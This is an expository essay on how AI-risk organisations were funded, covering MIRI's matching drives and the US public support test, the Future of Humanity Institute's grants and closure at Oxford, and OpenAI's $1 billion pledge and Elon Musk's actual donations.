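One of the backers planned to make his gift depend on how much other people gave. He had $1,100 to spare, and his employer, Microsoft, would match anything he donated. If the drive reached its goal, MIRI would get all of the $1,100. If it reached only 80 per cent, he would give 80 per cent and spend the rest on a party. He called the plan non-binding. Another backer had set out his terms in a digitally signed email.

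Such careful arrangements were probably unusual among the larger patrons. Evans had been giving for years before he offered a match. Thiel gave about $250,000 in the year before February 2011, when Tallinn and Evans were making the matching offer, and $250,000 again in the year of his own 2013–14 match. This is weak evidence that he had a sum in mind and used the match to give it.

Matching also changes when people give. During the Tallinn–Evans drive, one LessWrong reader regretted making an annual donation a few days too early and promised to make the next year's gift before the January deadline. That gift, of at least $1,000, would count towards the drive without raising the reader's total giving over the two years. Others did give extra in the summer of 2011, one adding $2,000 to a usual annual donation and another giving $512 on top of a monthly one.

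MIRI's accounts show that donations fell from $756,000 in 2010 to $664,000 in 2011, even though 2011 included part of the Tallinn–Evans matching drive and all of the summer one. Too much else changed between those years to blame the drives for the fall.

### Competing for other people's matching money

The shared schemes of 2018 were different, because MIRI could gain money that would otherwise have gone to other charities. On 27 November, Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million to match gifts made through Facebook, starting at 5 a.m. Eastern time. The money ran out within 16 seconds. By then 11 MIRI supporters, some following a tip sheet, had made 20 donations and secured $40,072.

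The blockchain company WeTrust ran a matching scheme that rewarded charities for having many donors. The scheme used Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and adapted a formula by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. The basic version of the formula adds the square roots of the gifts and squares the result. The match is this figure minus the sum of the gifts.

For example, a single gift of $100 has a square root of 10, and 10 squared is $100, so the charity gets no match. A hundred gifts of $1 have square roots that add up to 100, and 100 squared is $10,000, so the match is $9,900. A sponsor with limited money has to scale the matches down, but it can keep them in the same proportions.

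MIRI's 64 qualifying donations came to about 148 Ether. The next most successful charity, the Lupus Foundation, had 22 donations worth about 24 Ether. MIRI's donors gave about six times as much, but its match would be nearly 19 times as large under the basic formula, assuming gifts of equal size within each charity. MIRI says it received over 91 per cent of the matching money. Its supporters had studied the rules closely, and the rules allowed a small but committed group to do very well.

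### The arithmetic of monthly giving

Monthly donations arrive without a campaign, but a charity has to keep replacing the donors who stop giving. If 500 people each pledge $50 a month, their pledges total $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of the remaining donors leave every month and the charity recruits nobody new. It receives $25,000 in the first month, $24,500 in the second and $24,010 in the third. The total for the year is

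$25,000 × (1 − 0.98¹²) ÷ 0.02 ≈ $269,000.

About 392 of the 500 donors remain at the end of the first year, and they give about $211,000 in the second year as their number continues to fall. To stay at 500, the charity needs to recruit ten donors a month. At this rate of loss, a donor stays for 50 months on average and gives $2,500 in total, close to the average gift in MIRI's summer 2015 drive.

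In 2004 MIRI's monthly donors together gave $280 a month, far too little to pay for a researcher. That came to $3,360 a year, about a seventh of the $24,000 fellowship that the Atkinses had once paid Yudkowsky. By early 2011 his salary was $80,000, and $269,000 would have covered three such salaries, leaving $29,000 for other costs.

The same amount now pays for roughly one person for a year. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $2 million on outreach staff in 2026. Its communications team had about seven people and planned to hire more. If that budget covers seven to ten full-time posts, each would cost roughly $200,000 to $290,000 a year. A researcher probably costs about the same.

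Five hundred monthly donors would be more people than gave to any MIRI drive with a published donor count. They could support a small organisation in its early years, or one permanent post at a larger one. MIRI would have needed more than 13,000 such donors to cover its 2026 budget of about $8 million.

### Why small gifts matter for tax status

American charities have another reason to seek small donors. US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations, and private foundations face stricter rules. A private foundation pays tax on its investment income and has tighter limits on dealings with its insiders. Its donors can usually deduct less, and other foundations have to supervise grants to it more closely.

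A charity that relies on donations usually avoids this status by passing the public support test. The charity divides the support that counts as public by its total support, over the current tax year and the four before it. Gifts from any one individual, company or private foundation count as public only up to 2 per cent of total support, and close relatives are treated as one donor. Gifts from government bodies and most other publicly supported charities count in full, unless someone else earmarked the money for the recipient.

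The charity passes if at least one-third of its support is public. If the share is lower but at least 10 per cent, it can still qualify by showing that it works continuously to attract public support and meets other conditions, such as having a board that represents the community. A new charity has its first five years to build support. After that, it generally loses its status only if it fails for two years in a row.

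Take a charity that receives $10 million over five years. One donor gives $7 million, three others give $500,000 each, and many small donors give $1.5 million in total. The 2 per cent limit is $200,000.

| Source | Amount given | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | $7,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Three donors of $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $600,000 |
| Small donors | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
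| Total | $10,000,000 | $2,300,000 |

Public support is 23 per cent, so the charity fails the one-third test and has to rely on the 10 per cent rule. To reach one-third, it would need almost $1.4 million more in small gifts, nearly double what it has.

This gives a large donor a practical reason to offer a match, even if he would have given the money anyway. A charity with one large donor and many small ones can accept about $2.19 from the large donor for every $1 in small gifts and still pass the one-third test. A dollar-for-dollar match keeps it well within that limit.

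In an early appeal, MIRI warned its supporters that it was running short of public support and that small gifts would allow it to accept more from its main patrons. A LessWrong reader quoted the appeal in 2011. When MIRI wrote it, the public support test covered four years.

The result can change greatly if the largest donor gives through a donor-advised fund. The organisation that runs the fund is normally a public charity itself, so the IRS has generally counted its grants in full. In the example, the whole $7 million would count and public support would rise to 91 per cent, although the charity would still depend just as heavily on one person. In 2017 the IRS proposed tracing such grants back to the original donor for this test, which would return the figure to 23 per cent, but it left that change out of its 2023 draft regulations on donor-advised funds.

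A charity can also leave an "unusual grant" out of both public support and total support. To qualify, the gift must be unexpectedly large, big enough to endanger the charity's status, and attracted by the charity's public support. If the $7 million qualified, total support would be $3 million and the 2 per cent limit would be $60,000. Public support would then be 56 per cent, as long as none of the small donors had given more than $60,000. The exception suits a bequest or a windfall from a stranger, and a charity would have a much weaker case for excluding gifts from a founder who pays most of its bills every year.

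### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser was its first in six years, because large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made fundraisers unnecessary. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserves and set out to raise another $6 million. The total of $16 million would cover two years at its projected budget.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, offered to match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar. MIRI would receive only as much of the grant as other donors gave by 31 December. That left $4.4 million to raise from those donors.

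MIRI did not know who would respond. It had spent most of its history on technical research, but since about 2022 it had turned to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its earlier donors might not want to pay for that, but Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had just published a bestselling book on the subject, and their interviews had reached millions of people.

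By Christmas Eve MIRI had raised only $514,853 and stood to lose more than $1 million of the match. Another $1,287,584 came in during the last week, including $582,427 on the final day. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1,802,437, which secured the full match and brought the total to $3,402,437. This was 57 per cent of the target, although MIRI called it the best fundraising result in its history.

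The offer was stronger than most of MIRI's earlier ones, because MIRI would have lost the money if donors had not matched it. But it may not have created new money for AI safety. During the drive, a LessWrong reader pointed out that a donation might move the fund's money to MIRI from whatever the fund would otherwise have supported, so the match was valuable only to people who preferred MIRI to the alternatives.

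Donors gave about $202,000 more than they needed to secure the match, so any single donor who gave less than that could have withdrawn the gift without costing MIRI any matching money. They could not have known this at the time. MIRI's first count, in January, was just over $1.6 million, and the margin became clear only after it added late cheques, employers' contributions and grants from donor-advised funds.

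MIRI had roughly 350 donors, not many more than in 2018 despite the book's publicity. Of these, 195 were new and gave about $3,500 each on average. The 155 returning donors gave an average of about $7,200 each and supplied 62 per cent of the money. MIRI thought low cryptocurrency prices might have reduced gifts from some of its traditional supporters.

Because the December drive missed its target, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the drive. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, more than five times the total that donors had given to the drive in December.

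## Grants to an institute inside a university

FHI raised little money from the public and relied mainly on fixed-term grants, which were often for work on a particular subject. The institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and the university employed its staff and held its money, so FHI needed approval from outside the institute to accept a grant or hire a researcher. In its first decade, it had too little unrestricted money. By 2018 it had plenty, and its main difficulty was getting permission to spend it.

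### James Martin's gift

In 2005, James Martin, a technology entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a journalist's history of FHI, reports that no one had ever given the university more. Nick Bostrom, then a research fellow in philosophy, heard from a colleague that Martin wanted to fund work on the future, and took his own ideas to the university's fundraising office.

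The money reached the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which supported several research institutes within the University of Oxford. The School extended its initial three-year grant, and FHI received £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £186,000 a year.

According to Sandberg, the School gave FHI the broad task of looking for long-term problems, while the School's other institutes worked on narrower ones. The School also expected researchers to explain how their findings could change the world, which suited FHI.

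In 2011 FHI won a second grant from the School, worth £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, more than twice as much per year as the first. A private donor added £225,000. The grant paid for research on long-range technological change and its effects on society, a subject broad enough to include AI. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The programme also unexpectedly produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's widely quoted estimate that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs.

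Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* probably benefited from this long-term funding too. In 2009 he began a book about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, published in 2014. A grant with a fixed list of promised outputs would have made it harder to change plans in this way.

Accounts differ on when the School stopped funding the institute. Sandberg's figures end in 2014. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says direct funding ended in 2012, but that date probably refers only to the original grant. The School's announcement of a later donation, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), gives 2015.

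### Research that paid the bills

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of using medical technology to improve healthy people. It ran from 2006 to 2008 with money from the European Union. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, ENHANCE answered an EU call for proposals on topics that included enhancing human mental and physical capacities. The project covered thinking, mood, sport and lifespan, and its organisers promised academic publications, popular articles, a website, workshops and a conference.

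FHI and a neighbouring ethics centre at Oxford were responsible for the part on thinking. Sandberg recalls that FHI tried to produce the required "deliverables" while keeping time free for the questions its staff cared about most.

But ENHANCE also studied a subject that interested Bostrom and Sandberg, who had both been transhumanists since the 1990s. FHI kept working on human enhancement for about two years after the project ended. Its staff moved away from the subject around 2010, when they concluded that AI and global catastrophes were likely to matter more.

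In an online discussion about whether FHI or MIRI would make better use of a donation, Bostrom wrote that because FHI had too few private donors, "we have to chase academic funding pots". He said this forced FHI to do some work that was less relevant to the problems it considered important. He feared that potential donors would see this work as a reason not to give, which would make FHI rely even more on academic grants.

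Sandberg accepts much of this criticism. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, a very large output for such a small group. He concedes that a fair amount of the work may have served mainly to satisfy grant requirements. FHI also had to choose some of its researchers with academic convention in mind, because faculty from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels.

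The insurer Amlin gave FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on the computer models that insurers use to estimate losses from disasters such as hurricanes. This was more than private individuals gave FHI in all the years before 2016. The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced the collaboration.

If twenty insurers each build their own model, some will underestimate the cost of a hurricane and others will overestimate it, so a severe storm may bankrupt a few of them. But if all twenty buy the same model and it underestimates the cost, they will all have set aside too little money and could fail together, along with their reinsurers. This was a realistic concern because only three companies were significant suppliers of such models, according to INET Oxford's *Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more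 diverse risk models*, which describes a later study of the same problem.

The collaboration produced a white paper and a method of scoring this danger. The Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015) credits the white paper to a working party of 30 researchers and people from the industry.

The subject overlapped with FHI's earlier research. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg had pointed out that when experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that they have made a mistake may be larger than the probability itself. Even so, Sandberg judged the insurance work "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford institute. According to MS Amlin's *Computer models*, Sandberg had known nothing about insurance until a couple of years earlier, but Ough reports that he found it fascinating.

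The work also took up the time of people FHI needed elsewhere. Sandberg's history includes a photograph from January 2014 that shows a team of seven, identified only by their first names. The team apparently included Bostrom, a few months before *Superintelligence* came out, and Armstrong, one of the two AI safety researchers.

### What the published split leaves out

Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. His figures for these sources total about £4.2 million and give shares of 60, 22 and 18 per cent, so the split seems to cover only these three.

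That excludes ENHANCE, for which Sandberg gives no amount, and the $1.8 million (about £1.2 million at the time) in grants from 2015. The grants came from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that was distributing a gift from Elon Musk. If FHI had counted all the grant money as income for 2015, the Martin School's share would have fallen to just under half.

A third omission is a €2 million grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of academic research. FHI won it in 2015 but would have spent most of it after 2016. Because it omits ENHANCE and the ERC grant, the split understates FHI's reliance on academic funders.

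The table lists FHI's main known funding up to 2018.

| Years | Source | Amount | Main purpose | In the 60–20–20 split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | European Union (ENHANCE) | – | ethics of human enhancement | apparently not |
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3m | FHI's general research | yes |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School | £1.2m | effects of future technology | yes |
| 2012–2014 | a private donor | £225,000 | effects of future technology | probably, under private donors |
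| Before 2016 | private individuals | £760,000, perhaps including the gift above | – | yes |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | shared catastrophe models | yes |
| From 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | AI safety | apparently not |
| From 2015 | European Research Council | €2m | decisions about catastrophic risks | apparently not |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | reserves and new staff | after the period |
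| From 2018 | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.4m | AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy and training | after the period |

### Larger grants after 2014

FHI's income grew substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. The ERC grant was academic money, but it suited FHI far better than the insurance study had. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) explains that Bostrom's team wanted to improve on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid an activity that might cause grave harm until scientists understand it better. The rule is hard to apply when the research needed to understand a danger is itself dangerous. For example, an experiment that makes a virus more infectious might show how a pandemic could start, but it might also cause one.

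The team had some freedom to change its plans. According to CORDIS, the original proposal had three case studies: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), biotechnology that could also serve as a weapon, and AI. By the time of CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the year to March 2021, the team had replaced geoengineering with information hazards, the risks that come from spreading true information. The project's results included Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which argues that some future technology might devastate civilisation unless countries cooperate far more closely. The project also contributed to *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk.

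The ERC lets established researchers propose their own subjects, whereas ENHANCE had to fit a theme that officials had already chosen. By 2015, Bostrom had also published a bestselling book. Academic funders could therefore support FHI's central interests, but only after it had spent ten years building a reputation with funding from other sources.

Open Philanthropy then offered money with fewer conditions. In March 2017 it recommended £1,620,452 in general support, including the £1 million for FHI's reserves. FHI planned to spend the rest on junior staff. Open Philanthropy (2017) called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of the potential risks of advanced AI so far, and hoped the grant would help him do more work of this kind.

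Open Philanthropy also doubted how much good extra money would do. Bostrom was responsible for much of FHI's most influential work, but his own research already had funding and he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance, so doubling FHI's budget might produce much less than twice as much valuable research. Open Philanthropy thought FHI had limited policy experience and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology.

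Despite these reservations, Open Philanthropy agreed the following year to give FHI far more, up to about £13.4 million over three years. The maximum came to nearly £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's 2017 budget. The Martin School announced a maximum of £13.3 million, including £6 million up front, and called it the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million of the award, roughly 70 per cent of the maximum at exchange rates at the time. The biggest parts were for biosecurity, a research group on AI governance, and the Research Scholars Programme, which let young researchers spend two years exploring FHI's subjects. The award could also pay for up to eight graduate students.

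The 2017 grant was unrestricted, but Open Philanthropy tied the 2018 award to AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of how present actions affect the long-term future. Sandberg's description of this funding as unrestricted is therefore accurate only for the 2017 grant. The restriction did little to divert FHI's research, because FHI wanted to study these subjects.

Open Philanthropy continued to support FHI with smaller grants, including $3.1 million for the Research Scholars Programme in 2021. The grants it lists total about $20.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $250,000 by July 2022.

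In these later years, members of the public also began contacting the university to give FHI small sums. Sandberg gives no total and mentions the gifts mainly as a sign that people appreciated the research. FHI already had more money than it could easily spend when these donors arrived, whereas MIRI had taken years to build a circle of donors who knew its work.

### Why the money did not save FHI

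Being part of Oxford made it harder for FHI to use its new income to recruit. Its jobs had to fit the university's pay scales, and its appointments had to go through a faculty with little administrative capacity. According to Sandberg, it was almost impossible to hire senior researchers from disciplines other than philosophy. Carrick Flynn, an administrator, counted 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

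During the first wave of the Covid-19 pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that he wanted to extend to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the expansion did not go ahead. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire software engineers from outside.

In late 2020 FHI had to stop hiring and fundraising. Sandberg blames the faculty, while Ough attributes the freeze to the university. FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions, but much of the 2018 award remained unspent. Some of that award depended on recruitment, so the freeze would have made it hard for FHI to qualify for the remaining money and to spend what it already had.

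The freeze was especially damaging because FHI usually gave researchers contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that dismissing university staff was practically impossible, so short contracts allowed FHI to take chances on unusual people. FHI offered to extend only about 30 per cent of these contracts. Once the freeze prevented it from recruiting replacements, the institute could shrink rapidly without dismissing anyone.

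The 2017 reserves did not solve this problem either. Open Philanthropy had meant them to cover gaps between grants, but after 2020 FHI lacked permission to hire.

FHI's AI governance group, by then its largest team, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017, before the largest award.

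At the request of FHI's leaders, Open Philanthropy asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that this was badly received. The leaders also considered appointing a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford. According to Ough, Bostrom later said he wished he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020.

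In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

### Oxford's side of the dispute

The university has explained very little in public. A statement in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024), first published on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. In reply to Ough's detailed questions, Oxford said only that it regularly reviewed how best to organise its research. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment.

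Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. This fits Sandberg's complaint about the faculty's limited administrative capacity. Limited capacity explains the hiring freeze better than it explains the ban on fundraising, since donors might have paid for more administrators. Open Philanthropy made one grant of $400,000 for administrative and operational support. But a new grant would have brought more paperwork, as the 308 emails suggest.

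Some of the criticism of FHI comes from former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute in its earlier years, wrote in an online discussion of Sandberg's report that the breakdown "was not one-sided". He thought Bostrom's poor handling of relations with the faculty was probably the biggest single cause. He had left long before the freeze, so he could not speak directly about the final years. But Cotton-Barratt, who was there until 2021, wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university.

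FHI irritated administrators in many small ways. Its staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without completing risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These problems would not normally close an institute, but they help explain why tired administrators might have been unwilling to take on more of FHI's work.

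FHI and the philosophy faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Ough thinks this difference grew as FHI attracted money with fewer obligations. Academic grants had pushed FHI towards less relevant subjects, but had also given it reasons to produce work that the faculty could recognise as good. Open Philanthropy's money removed much of that pressure, but FHI remained just as dependent on the faculty.

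The faculty did not oppose every institute of this kind. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future and had links to effective altruism, was still part of the faculty when FHI closed. Ough describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand.

A scandal in 2023 made FHI's position worse, but it cannot have caused the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier. That January Bostrom published and apologised for an email from 1996 in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had influenced the decision to close FHI, and the university said it had not.

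### Sandberg's advice on funding

Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on subject is worth more than a large sum. The Martin School's first grant, of £186,000 a year, supports this view. It helped keep FHI going while its staff worked on questions that had little academic standing. The 2018 award was more than twenty times as large per year, but FHI could not spend much of it.

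But the 2018 award also lasted several years and gave FHI considerable freedom, so its terms do not explain why it failed. Sandberg's other main lesson, that FHI did not invest enough in its relationship with the faculty, comes closer to explaining the failure. He also advises new institutes to avoid strict requirements for academic credentials and to develop a clearer structure as they grow, which he thinks FHI partly failed to do. The governance team instead solved the problem by leaving Oxford, so it no longer needed the faculty's permission to hire.

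## OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge and the money that arrived

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion". By the end of 2021 it had received about $133 million in donations. Elon Musk had proposed the $1 billion figure, but he stopped his regular gifts in 2017 during a dispute over who would control OpenAI. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced a company that could take money from investors.

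### How $100 million became $1 billion

In June 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, described the planned laboratory to Musk as a group of seven to ten people that could grow. In October, according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman suggested that Musk commit $100 million to start with and asked for a further $30 million over five years. He hoped to sign up Bill Gates the following week, but expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Musk replied that they needed to discuss governance, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

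In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a statement about their dispute, OpenAI (2024) said that Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them by email that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

Musk seems to have chosen the $1 billion figure mainly to impress potential recruits. While he and Altman were drafting the announcement, he wrote that its "whole point" was "to attract top talent", and his draft admitted that the pay would be low compared with other offers. There is no sign that either man had drawn up a budget for that amount.

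Musk's offer also made him responsible for most of the money. Other donors eventually gave about $95 million, which left him about $905 million to cover. He gave about $38 million. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he conceded he had spoken of committing up to $1 billion, according to AIChief's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*. He said he gave less because he lost faith in the mission. His promise was probably informal, since OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him.

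### Who gave

TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* lists nine backers from the original announcement: Musk, Altman, Brockman, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon, the technology company Infosys, and the nonprofit YC Research.

At least four of the donors who pledged money to OpenAI gave something. Musk donated, as did Hoffman through his foundation and Amazon through its cloud computing business. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and later forgave the loan. YC Research donated nothing, according to TechStory's summary of the tax filings. It is unclear how much the other four gave, if anything. In November 2017 Musk complained that OpenAI had "all these names on the website" who had not contributed.

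Open Philanthropy, one of the largest donors, was not on the list. Its $30 million grant of 2017, funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made up more than a fifth of everything OpenAI raised, assuming OpenAI received the full amount.

Some of the help was not in cash. Microsoft offered cheap computing power in 2016 in return for being credited as a sponsor. In 2018 donors gave OpenAI $5 million in shares and intellectual property valued at $600,000, according to the tax return in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*.

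The table shows the charity's finances in millions of dollars, based on the tax filings on ProPublica. It excludes the for-profit company that OpenAI announced in 2019.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | less than 0.01 | 1.4 | 19.9 |
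| 2022 | less than 0.01 | 1.3 | 18.6 |
| 2023 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 2024 | less than 0.01 | 7.8 | 14.0 |

Donations from 2016 to 2021 add up to $133.2 million, the same total that OpenAI (2025) reported in a court motion for the years to 2020. About 98 per cent of the money had arrived by the end of 2019.

### Musk's payments

According to the January 2026 court order on FindLaw, Musk's $38 million included gifts of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. The remaining $25.3 million is about five quarterly gifts. He made the last one in May 2017, so if he never skipped a quarter, he made the first in about May 2016.

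Musk kept paying rent on OpenAI's office space for more than three years after his quarterly gifts stopped. PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* dates the whole $38 million to before June 2017, which can be true only of the quarterly gifts. OpenAI shared the office space with Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, according to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*.

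Musk gave first through YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, and later through donor-advised funds. Neither side in the lawsuit identified a gift that YC.org or a fund failed to pass on as he had directed.

If Musk began giving in May 2016, he gave $15 million in quarterly gifts that year, but OpenAI reported only $13.8 million in donations from everyone. Routing gifts through YC.org may explain the difference, because some of his money was probably still there when the year ended.

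Musk had publicly claimed to have given far more. *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) reported that he had lowered his claim from about $100 million to $50 million in May 2023. At the trial he said he had given $38 million, but argued that his reputation had also been valuable to OpenAI.

Elon Musk's $38 million was about 29 per cent of the donations OpenAI received by 2021. Yet in November 2017 he complained that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions", according to Brockman's notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Both figures could be right, because most of the other donors' money came later.

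| Period | All donations | From Musk | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | $47.0m | about $28m | about 60% |
| 2018–2021 | $86.2m | about $10m | about 12% |
| Total | $133.2m | about $38m | about 29% |

The division of Musk's money is approximate. The court order puts his payments after February 2018 at just under $10 million, all for rent, and the table assumes that OpenAI counted the rent as a donation. His share for 2016 and 2017 is still below 70 per cent, but he was speaking in early November and referring only to cash. If OpenAI had received $40 million in cash by then, he would have been right. The other $7 million could have been gifts in kind or money that arrived in the last weeks of the year.

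### The rising cost of computing

In 2017 OpenAI was training an AI system to play the video game Dota 2, and its founders realised they would need much more computing power than planned. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, explained why in two emails to Musk, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

Until recently, Sutskever wrote, a large computer cluster had let a laboratory run more experiments at once but could not make a single big experiment run faster, so university laboratories could compete with Google. Researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of processors in one experiment, which could be a hundred times bigger than an experiment on a single machine and take about as long. Sutskever thought that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had therefore grown by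 a factor of ten to a hundred.

In July 2017 OpenAI had about 600 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI systems. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for the next year. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

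Donors could probably have paid for the first year of this plan. The GPUs would have cost at most $18 million, and OpenAI raised $33 million in 2017. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially each year. He thought OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people, with less than $10 billion of hardware, a limit ten times the size of the pledge.

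Musk already doubted that a charity was the right structure. In December 2016 he had told colleagues at Neuralink that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because there was less sense of urgency. In July 2017, according to Brockman, he said that a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit business in 2018, doing research and making hardware.

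### The dispute over control

On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's system beat leading players at a one-on-one version of Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The founders spent the following six weeks negotiating over a new company.

They disagreed mainly about control. One proposal gave Musk 51.2 per cent of the shares, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11 per cent each, and employees some of the rest. Musk also wanted to appoint four directors, while the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people. Brockman and Sutskever wanted a guarantee that no one would have absolute control of AGI.

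Musk stopped his quarterly gifts during these talks. In late August Jared Birchall, who managed his family office, told him he had held back the usual $5 million and asked whether to continue. Musk said yes. Birchall later wrote that the payment was ready to go out when he learned that funding was "on pause" until Brockman and Sutskever "came to terms on the right path moving forward", according to AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*.

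On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied nine minutes later that they should either start something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would not fund OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay", and that otherwise he would be a fool giving them free money to create a startup. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

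Musk had made no quarterly donation since May when he sent this email, though people often treat it as the moment he cut off OpenAI's funding. He had paused his donations during the talks, and now he openly refused to resume them. He also changed his condition for new money, from agreement on a path forward in August, which at that stage meant a for-profit company, to a commitment to the charity in September.

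In early October Musk offered more specific terms through Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, he wanted two more seats on the board, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to leave for some time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they did. They never accepted, because they doubted that a charity could raise enough money and feared that Musk might start a competitor while they were bound to stay. He then tried to persuade them to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his electric car company.

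### A short runway and the 2018 fundraising drive

Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk's decision to suspend his quarterly donations in 2017 had left OpenAI in "a very tough position", with "an extremely short runway of cash" (The Verge, trial note, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, 2026). Hoffman gave money for salaries and other running costs.

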